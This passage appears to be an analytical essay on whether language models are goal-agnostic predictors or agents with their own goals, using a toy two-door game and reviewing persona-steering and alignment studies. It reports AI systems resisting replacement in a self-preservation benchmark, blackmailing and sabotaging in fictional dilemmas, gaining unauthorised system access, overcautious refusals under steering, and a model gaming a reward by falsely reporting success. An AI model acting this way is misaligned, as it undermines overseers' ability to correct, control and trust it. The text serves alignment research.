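Here q is how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w is how willing the model is to write it regardless of the persona. An example with invented numbers illustrates why w matters for goal agnosticism. Suppose a bold character's persona favours pressing on over holding back by 4 to 1, and a timid character's persona favours holding back by 4 to 1. If the model is neutral, the bold character presses on with probability 0.8 and the timid one with probability 0.2, which average 0.5. If the model itself favours holding back by 2 to 1, these probabilities fall to 0.67 and 0.11, which average 0.39. The opposed personas no longer cancel out, and the MEG of their pooled choices rises from zero to about 0.02.

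Such a tendency would not depend on the persona, but it need not belong to the predictor in general. Zhang and colleagues describe the default as that of the post-trained assistant, so their experiment compares a character with the Assistant in the same situation. Post-training may have produced the caution, and a base model might not share it. The persona also affected behavior, since with five of the six models the character crossed a line about four times in five when its persona called for it. The persona can play a part even when the character and the Assistant act alike. If Mira and the Assistant would both open the key's door, removing Mira's persona does not change the action, although her wish was a sufficient reason for her choice.

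### Scores for goals in the prompt

Other experiments give a model a goal and measure how well it pursues it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* defines a score that allows for limited ability:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's abilities − random performance)

If Mira can always tell from the text where the key is, her best performance is 100% and her score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If a separate test shows that she misreads the text one time in five, her best performance is 80% and her score is 1. Her MEG is 0.19 in both cases.

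In the experiment, researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a simulated set of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%, so an accurate estimate required repeated measurements. The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when this was its only task. They used those errors to calculate how tall a tower the model could build if it measured equally well during the larger task.

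Most models fell short of this level, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when prompted to "really go for it", but still fell short of the calculated level. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

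The score applies to the prompted system. The goal of building a tall tower comes from the prompt, and another prompt could ask the same model for the shortest tower. A model that did both equally well would score high on both but have no preference about tower height that holds across prompts. The paper states that it measures only the goal in the prompt. A goal from fine-tuning, such as keeping answers short, could lower the score by discouraging the model from measuring carefully.

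One result may concern the model more directly. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the paper treats goal-directedness as an intrinsic property of a model. If it is intrinsic, it resembles diligence more than a preference for any outcome. But the researchers did not vary the persona, so they cannot tell whether a model is diligent in every role or only as the Assistant.

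### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also tests gpt-oss-20b, which moves through a grid towards a goal described in the prompt. The model made more mistakes on larger and more maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model followed the task rather than a habit tied to particular layouts.

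When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the model collected it 67% of the time. The study suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

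This attraction did not come from the goal in the prompt, so it is better evidence about the weights than success at the task would be. But it is still conditional on a text that describes a game with a key in it, so it could be a preference of the game-playing persona or a common pattern in text about games.

The researchers also trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The better type identified around 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one, so some failures may reflect a wrong belief about the grid rather than a weak goal. But the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did. Altering the internal activity changed the moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain tokens.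 The reconstructed grid is related to the model's choices, but the experiment does not establish that it causes them.

### Directions that change the character

Other researchers have had more success with interventions inside the network. One method uses *persona vectors*, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Researchers record the network's activity during responses that show a trait, such as flattery, and during responses that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

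v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a positive multiple of v to the model's internal activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far that activity extends in the direction of v.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended this from traits to whole characters. They prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activity for each. The roles differed most between fantastical characters and ones that resemble the Assistant. They defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activity of the default Assistant minus the average over the other roles.

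Moving the activity away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen 3 32B played an economist and a user asked where it came from, its reply normally named its developer, Alibaba. After the intervention, its reply gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger interventions often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Moving the activity towards the Assistant made harmful replies less common when a prompt assigned a harmful persona. Without the intervention, such prompts drew harmful replies between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model.

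Part of this axis exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models produced more speakers who described themselves as therapists or consultants, and fewer with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base model could already write.

A model's position on the axis depends strongly on the text it has just received. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply. Requests for help with code kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. Lu and colleagues could limit this movement by setting a minimum τ for the activity h along the axis v:

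h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The formula raises the activity to τ if it is below that minimum and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With the best settings, this reduced harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

These results partly match a causal model with a variable for who is speaking, since changing the internal direction changes the speaker and the replies change to match. But such a model would not predict the mystical prose. The axis also does not represent what a character wants, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant on it, yet the demon gives more harmful replies.

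### A direction for what a character prefers

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences directly. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and calculated a utility for each task from the choices. They then found a direction in each network's activity that predicted these utilities. In Gemma, they added this direction to the activity at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. Varying the strength of this change moved the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

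Gilg and colleagues found the direction using only the Assistant's choices, but it also worked for six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a character who enjoys cruelty. The cruel persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the Assistant's direction predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. In steering tests across the personas, the chance of choosing the favoured task went from about 5% to 95% on average. Steering could even make the cruel persona choose a helpful task.

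In terms of the two-door game, this direction behaves like a variable for how good an option seems to the current character. Strengthening it at the words "left door" should send both Mira and Ned to the left. A persona-level causal model predicts the same if it includes this evaluation as a step between the character's wish and the choice. Replacing Mira's wish with Ned's would instead make her avoid the key wherever it was. The steering experiment does not test this. The prompts come closer to testing it, because harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones along this direction under the cruel persona and lower under the Assistant.

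The match is incomplete. Applying the direction throughout a text changed more than choices between tasks. At one strength, Gemma complied with 65% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, and steering the opposite way made it raise unfounded safety concerns about harmless requests. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen. A direction from Qwen's default Assistant also predicted almost nothing about a sadistic persona that the researchers had trained into the weights (correlation −0.10). The good causal evidence is therefore limited to prompted personas in Gemma.

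Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single agent behind the personas, as in the shoggoth view. Such an agent might bias the predictions for every persona towards the same preferences. They found that a direction learned from one persona gave predictions biased towards that persona's preferences, with no special bias towards the Assistant's. This is evidence against a simple version of the view, in which every persona retains some of the Assistant's preferences, but only weak evidence against a hidden agent that has no preference among these tasks.

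Beliefs seem to depend less on a prompted persona than preferences do. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an ether. They then applied classifiers that distinguish true from false statements by the model's internal activity. The model identified itself as the character in every test, but its internal representation of what is true changed little. The classifiers scored falsehoods the character would have believed as somewhat less false than comparable ones the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the classifiers may detect how likely a statement is to appear in text, not whether the model believes it. Still, the result fits the secret swap, where Mira's beliefs differ from what the weights encode.

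### Preferences that outlast a change of persona

If a preference comes from the weights, an instruction to play somebody else may not remove it. *More Than Just Style* (2026) tests models trained to decide by "feeling" or by "thinking", two types from a popular personality scheme. The training had large effects. In conversations about recommendations, one model's feeling version asked for more information in 75% of its replies, compared with 6% for its thinking version. Prompting for the opposite personality reversed some choices but did not consistently override the training.

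*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a smaller effect in models without such training. Models were less reliable at choosing the action that expressed a named value when told to impersonate somebody who held that value than when told to pick the matching action. Gemini's accuracy fell by 3.9% on average. The drop persisted on questions where the model had already identified the right action, so a failure to recognise the value does not explain it. The model's own values may have interfered, or it may have imagined a person who balances several values.

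Both studies concern ordinary choices, but shutdown matters more for goal agnosticism because avoiding it is a possible shared sub-goal. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 decisions about replacing one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model made every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which the model favoured keeping the old system when it was the system in use and installing the new one when it was the replacement.

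The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and most models exceeded 40%. Random answers would produce a rate of 25%, but they would favour the other system in both roles just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that pattern extremely rare. In a neutral role, the models generally made the same decisions as they did in the role of the replacement. The bias therefore came mainly from models resisting removal when they had the role of the system in use.

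The same weights defend whichever system the prompt tells them to be. If the target variable is which of the two systems runs, the reversed decisions cancel out, like those of Mira and Ned, but if it is whether the speaker's own system runs, they all favor the same outcome. A shared sub-goal would produce this pattern. However, two roles are a very small sample of personas, and assigning a model to one side of a comparison may also suggest that it should argue for that side.

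Changes to the prompt support a conditional reading, although they do not remove the bias completely. The table gives the self-preservation rate for two versions of Qwen3-30B:

| Addition to the prompt | Standard version | Version that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
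| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's rate also fell to 19.7% when the prompt mentioned an evaluation, so a low rate may partly result from a model detecting the test. A low rate can also reflect excessive deference. In comparisons with real systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often accepted replacement by models with worse results than its own.

More dramatic tests of self-preservation are similarly hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two such studies and rates both as weak positive evidence. In one, 16 models faced an emergency in which a harmful action was the only way to preserve their goal, so they may have been solving the problem they were given. The review concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to other goals from simpler responses to the scenario's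 design. Neither study tested quieter strategies, such as hiding abilities or acquiring resources.

### What these experiments leave untested

None of these studies measures how often a wide range of personas avoid shutdown, and the shared sub-goal argument depends on that frequency. An experimenter could give one model many characters with different final goals, including some who, like Ned, lose nothing by stopping. Each character would face the same choice, and a program would carry out its decision. The experimenter could then calculate MEG towards continued operation with and without the persona as a target variable. Running the same test on a base model would show whether any common tendency comes from post-training.

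The test should also vary whether the shutdown affects the current character, another character run on the same weights, or the whole model. If characters with no reason of their own to protect the model still protected it, that would be better evidence of a goal in the predictor than any number of characters protecting themselves.

None of these studies transfers the internal activity for a specific wish from one persona to another and then checks whether the choice follows the desired object when that object is moved. They also don't give a model control over its later prompts to see whether it would try to influence them.

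## Assistants trained to keep to one persona

The argument that a language model is a goal-agnostic predictor relies on different prompts producing characters with different goals. Companies that sell AI assistants try to reduce this variety, because they want the same character to answer every user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its assistant to have, and has a crucial role in training. If such training succeeds, the character's goals become harder to separate from the model's.

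### Raising Mira's share of the prompts

Suppose developers fine-tune the two-door model so that a growing share of prompts, s, yields a character like Mira and the rest yield one like Ned. Over all prompts, the character opens the key's door with probability 0.2 + 0.6s. As in the shutdown example, a goal that ignores the prompt comes closer to predicting the choices as well as one that includes it as s grows. The last column of the table gives the average number of randomly sampled choices an observer needs before the evidence favours the conditional description ("it seeks the key under some prompts and avoids it under others") by 20 to 1.

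| Share of prompts that yield Mira | Chance of opening the key's door | MEG without the prompt as a target | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.12 | 41 |
| 99% | 0.794 | 0.18 | 365 |
| 99.9% | 0.7994 | 0.19 | about 3,600 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.19 | no number is enough |

At a share of 99.9%, an observer who samples prompts at random would struggle to find any sign that the wish for the key is conditional. An observer who knows which prompts still yield Ned would need only about four of Ned's choices to see that it is. As the share rises, conditional preferences therefore become hard to distinguish from unconditional ones much sooner for ordinary users than for somebody who searches for exceptions.

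Real assistants have such exceptions. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only a request for a poem about cats, without the usual dialogue format, the model treated the request as part of a code notebook and wrote the rest of the file. In their experience, what post-trained models write outside dialogues looks very similar to a base model's text. The Assistant's preferences may therefore hold for nearly every prompt that users send, but not for every prompt the model can receive.

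A prompt can also change the character within a dialogue. To choose personas for their experiments, Gilg and colleagues gave a post-trained Gemma model fifteen paragraph-long persona descriptions and measured its preferences over 500 tasks under each. They looked for personas whose preferences differed measurably from the Assistant's and from each other's, and found enough for their set of six. This shows that post-training had not fixed one set of preferences for all prompts. It does not show how much a typical instruction changes preferences, because they selected the personas for their differences.

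### Selecting a persona that the predictor already contains

How the network behaves under prompts it wasn't trained on depends on what post-training does to it. According to the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the network could already write. Pre-training gives the network a probability distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example pairs an input x with an output y and acts as evidence about the Assistant. It makes hypotheses that predict y in response to x more probable and hypotheses that predict something else less probable.

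Suppose the two-door game has a new character, called the Assistant, who is equally likely to resemble Mira or Ned. Developers train the model on stories in which the Assistant opens the door with the key. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of a Mira-like Assistant by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after five examples the odds are 1,024 to 1. Training has taught the model that the Assistant is a character who wants the key, rather than creating that wish, and the Assistant may then acquire other traits that usually go with it.

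The main evidence for the persona selection model is that narrow training has side effects of this kind. Marks and colleagues review experiments by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example saying that the United States has 38 states. In each case, a person who showed the trained behavior would be more likely to show the other one too. Training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly malicious if the user's prompt explicitly asks for such code, in which case writing it is evidence of obedience rather than malice.

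In the online discussion of the persona selection model, a commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed benevolent would also have seemed to confirm it. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples insert security holes for no apparent reason, and that the theory predicts only more malicious behaviour than before, not a high rate of it. Both have a point, because the theory predicts the direction of the change better than its size. Suppose one programmer in a thousand is malicious, and malicious programmers are nine times as likely to write such code. One example then raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 0.9%, which is a large relative increase, but the programmer is still almost certainly not malicious.

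*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the idea more directly, using models trained on stories in which contrasting characters react differently to a trigger, such as an instruction not to recommend something. After training, the models' assistant reacted like whichever character resembled it more. It did so even when the trigger appeared in the first message, although less often than in longer conversations. The effect also occurred with other personas assigned by a prompt, and with personas that base models played after seeing a few examples. We would expect this if the network transfers traits between characters that it represents as similar.

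*Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers weaker support. Its classifiers detected emotion as accurately in the internal activity of base models as in that of post-trained models, which suggests that post-training refines existing representations. But a network that had become an agent in its own right could use the same representations, so we cannot infer from their presence what controls the behaviour.

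Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains all of a model's behaviour, that it is a single consistent character, or that the network always stays in character. For example, a prompt with many samples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests can make it comply with another, because the samples are overwhelming evidence about what this Assistant does. They also accept that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for using software tools, and describe this as the network learning that the Assistant has the ability. These allowances are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because almost any new behaviour could count as something the network has learned about the Assistant.

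### An agent that uses a simulator

Reinforcement learning could also turn the network itself into an agent that draws on simulated characters when they are useful. Suppose one chess network learns to imitate a grandmaster's moves, and another, like AlphaZero, learns by reinforcement to win. Both play as if they wanted to win, but the imitator also reproduces the grandmaster's probable mistakes, while AlphaZero's training discourages any move that makes it less likely to win. AlphaZero learned without human games, so its agency cannot come from a persona. Marks and colleagues accept this, and ask why reinforcement learning should give a different result when it starts from a language model.

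Suppose developers give the model a reward of 1 whenever the character gets the key in the two-door game. The expected reward equals the probability of opening the key's door, so training pushes this probability towards 1. If nobody in the training text plays better than Mira, selecting among existing characters cannot raise it above 0.8, so a model that always gets the key is no longer imitating anyone in its data.

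The transition could be gradual. At first, a network rewarded for winning at chess might do best by playing whatever move a simulated grandmaster would choose. With more training, it could learn to recognise positions in which those moves tend to lose. Eventually it might use the simulated player's knowledge of how the pieces move but disregard the player's judgement. Long delays between an action and its reward would strengthen this tendency, because the network would have to learn for itself which intermediate steps are worth taking. The goal would then belong to the network and could persist if the persona changed.

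Marks and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this has happened to current assistants. Post-training rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show, so adapting an existing persona is a simple way to earn the reward. They also expect training to reuse mechanisms the network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. It is uncertain how much post-training teaches from scratch. They cite Guo and colleagues, who found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but also Donoway and colleagues, whose small models seem to have learned new abilities from training on difficult chess puzzles. Both reasons would be weaker if developers rewarded models for work that no human in the training text has done.

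### A persona that training turns into something else

The two accounts assume that we can still tell the persona from the network. A commenter on the persona selection model doubted this, quoting the forecast scenario *AI 2027* to explain why. In the scenario, pre-training produces flexible circuitry for simulating authors, and further training fixes the author as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Reinforcement learning on long tasks then gradually distorts this identity. For example, the model's concept of honesty may narrow until it permits convenient falsehoods. A sub-goal such as gathering resources may start as a way to help users and become a goal in itself, because working out each time how it helps them takes computation.

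Someone who co-wrote the persona selection model asked whether such goals would belong to the Assistant or to the language model. The commenter answered that they would be the Assistant's, but that the two would no longer be clearly distinct. The co-author suggested that something descended from the Assistant might remain but resemble no character in the pre-training text. On this view, the agent would have developed from a persona but would not be one that the base model could have produced.

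Simulation and learned goals could also jointly influence each choice. Suppose reinforcement multiplies every character's odds of opening the key's door by four. Mira's odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94, and Ned's rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5. With equal numbers of prompts about each, a goal that ignores the prompt now has a MEG of 0.10, and a goal that depends on the prompt has a MEG of 0.23. The model has acquired a general tendency to seek the key, but its choices still depend on which character it is writing.

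### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

The next table compares these possibilities in the two-door game. The last column covers prompts that don't name the character, for which the original model assigns equal probability to Mira and Ned.

| Effect of further training | Key's door when the prompt names Mira | When it names Ned | When it names nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
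| Mira becomes the default character | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The network seeks the key in every story | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every character becomes more inclined to seek the key | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

The unnamed prompts resemble ordinary use of an assistant, and they distinguish poorly between a default persona and a general tendency. The prompts about Ned do this much better, so an evaluator should test a trained preference on characters who have a reason to act against it.

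Improved performance alone would be ambiguous, because it can occur without further training. A program can sample from the same predictor in a way that favours likely words, for example by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. Mira then opens the key's door with probability 0.94, but Ned's probability of opening it falls to 0.06. A learned tendency to seek the key would raise Ned's probability.

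These tests assume that the network's goal is the key itself. They would miss a hidden goal that is served by portraying Ned faithfully, such as earning a reward for convincing stories. To detect such a goal, an evaluator would have to find a situation in which portraying Ned faithfully and earning the reward require different words.

Marks and colleagues describe a real case in which a preference appeared outside the Assistant's own words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message, which promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and had the model continue the message with the result. In one example, heads led to a probability problem that the model preferred, and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model usually gave each result a probability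 of about 50%.

The researchers tried 50 versions, varying the tasks and which task went with heads, so a habit of writing "heads" does not explain the pattern. The changed assignments work like the announced swap in the two-door game. If we count the task as the outcome, the reported coin flip responds to its consequences as a decision would, although no character in the text makes that decision. To complete the test under the adaptation criterion, an experimenter would also have to check that the pattern disappears when the coin no longer determines the task.

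This is evidence against treating a post-trained model as a neutral predictor that only produces the Assistant's words, but it does not establish what the model is instead. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that it may expect stories to go the way the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything it writes. An experimenter could repeat the coin flips in stories whose main character has the opposite preferences. If the effect comes from expectations about the story, the results should then favour that character, whereas if the network has its own preferences, they should still favour the Assistant's choice. Leakage would probably produce something in between, which would be hard to distinguish from a weak preference in the network.

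A commenter proposed another test, in which researchers would train a classifier to recognise the network's internal activity when the Assistant lies. They would then apply it to a model that deceives by switching between personas, none of which lies. If the classifier missed this deception, monitoring the persona alone would not be enough.

### How far a trained character holds

The choice between the accounts matters less in practice if training gives a model the same good character everywhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports research at Anthropic on how far such training reaches. The researchers placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the AI could pursue its goal, or avoid shutdown, by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

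Their most obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice achieved the same improvement with far less data. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test could improve the score without improving behaviour as much elsewhere. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

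*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) formally models why coverage matters. A trainer prescribes actions in some situations, and the trainee follows them there but acts elsewhere on its own bias, which it has adjusted in response to the training. If that bias can vary in any way between situations, generalisation has no value, and the trainer can correct only the situations that the training covers. Generalisation therefore requires something that links different situations. A persona could do this, since evidence about a character in one story is also evidence about that character in another.

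Kutasov and colleagues tried to strengthen this connection by training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The result fits the persona selection model well, because the training changed the network's predictions about AI characters without rewarding any choice in the test.

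The trained character was still partly tied to its name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that in those cases the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Their models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they believe themselves, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. As with Mira and Ned, a name in the prompt still changes which preferences appear.

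The benefits of the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but the training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. The result therefore does not show that the character would survive long training that rewarded something else. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

Newer models still act out of character. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes experiments in which leading models, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards during evaluations, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company blames its operational security and two alignment problems,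 including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The task in the prompt apparently outweighed the character that was supposed to stay the same across prompts. It is unclear from these incidents whether the cause was an overzealous Assistant persona or a drive to finish tasks that reinforcement learning had built into the network.

Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is similarly cautious. Alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Failures may also become harder to explain. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so investigators increasingly need to examine its internal activity.

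### Where the criteria now agree

Training an assistant to keep to one persona changes the results of some criteria but not others. The next table assumes that the persona wants the key and compares fine-tuning on examples of its behaviour with reinforcement learning that rewards getting the key.

| Criterion | Fine-tuning on examples | Reward for getting the key |
|---|---|---|
| MEG over ordinary prompts | Model and persona both score towards the key | Model and persona both score towards the key |
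| MEG over prompts for opposed characters | Model and persona can differ | They agree only if the opposed characters also seek the key |
| Incentives during training | Only the persona has an incentive to control who gets the key | Both have this incentive |
| Adaptation, with the training process included | The process adapts to improve predictions, the persona to get the key | Both adapt to get the key |
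| Adaptation, with the weights fixed | Only the persona adapts, when the text reveals a change | Only the persona adapts, when the text reveals a change |

MEG is the easiest criterion to bring into agreement because it requires only that most prompts produce the same behaviour. The other criteria depend on how that behaviour arose, so fine-tuning on examples does not change their verdicts from pre-training, however consistent the persona becomes. Even reinforcement learning does not change the last row once the weights are fixed.

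Rewards in real training rarely match the persona's goal as neatly as in the right-hand column. Suppose a rater reads only the last sentence of each story and rewards the model if that sentence says Mira got the key. A model that writes the whole story can earn the full reward by always reporting success, whichever door she opens. Its decision then affects its reward through the report and not through the key. Mira, the persona, would count as an agent that wants the key. The model together with its training process would also count as an agent, but the training process would favour a story that says she has the key.
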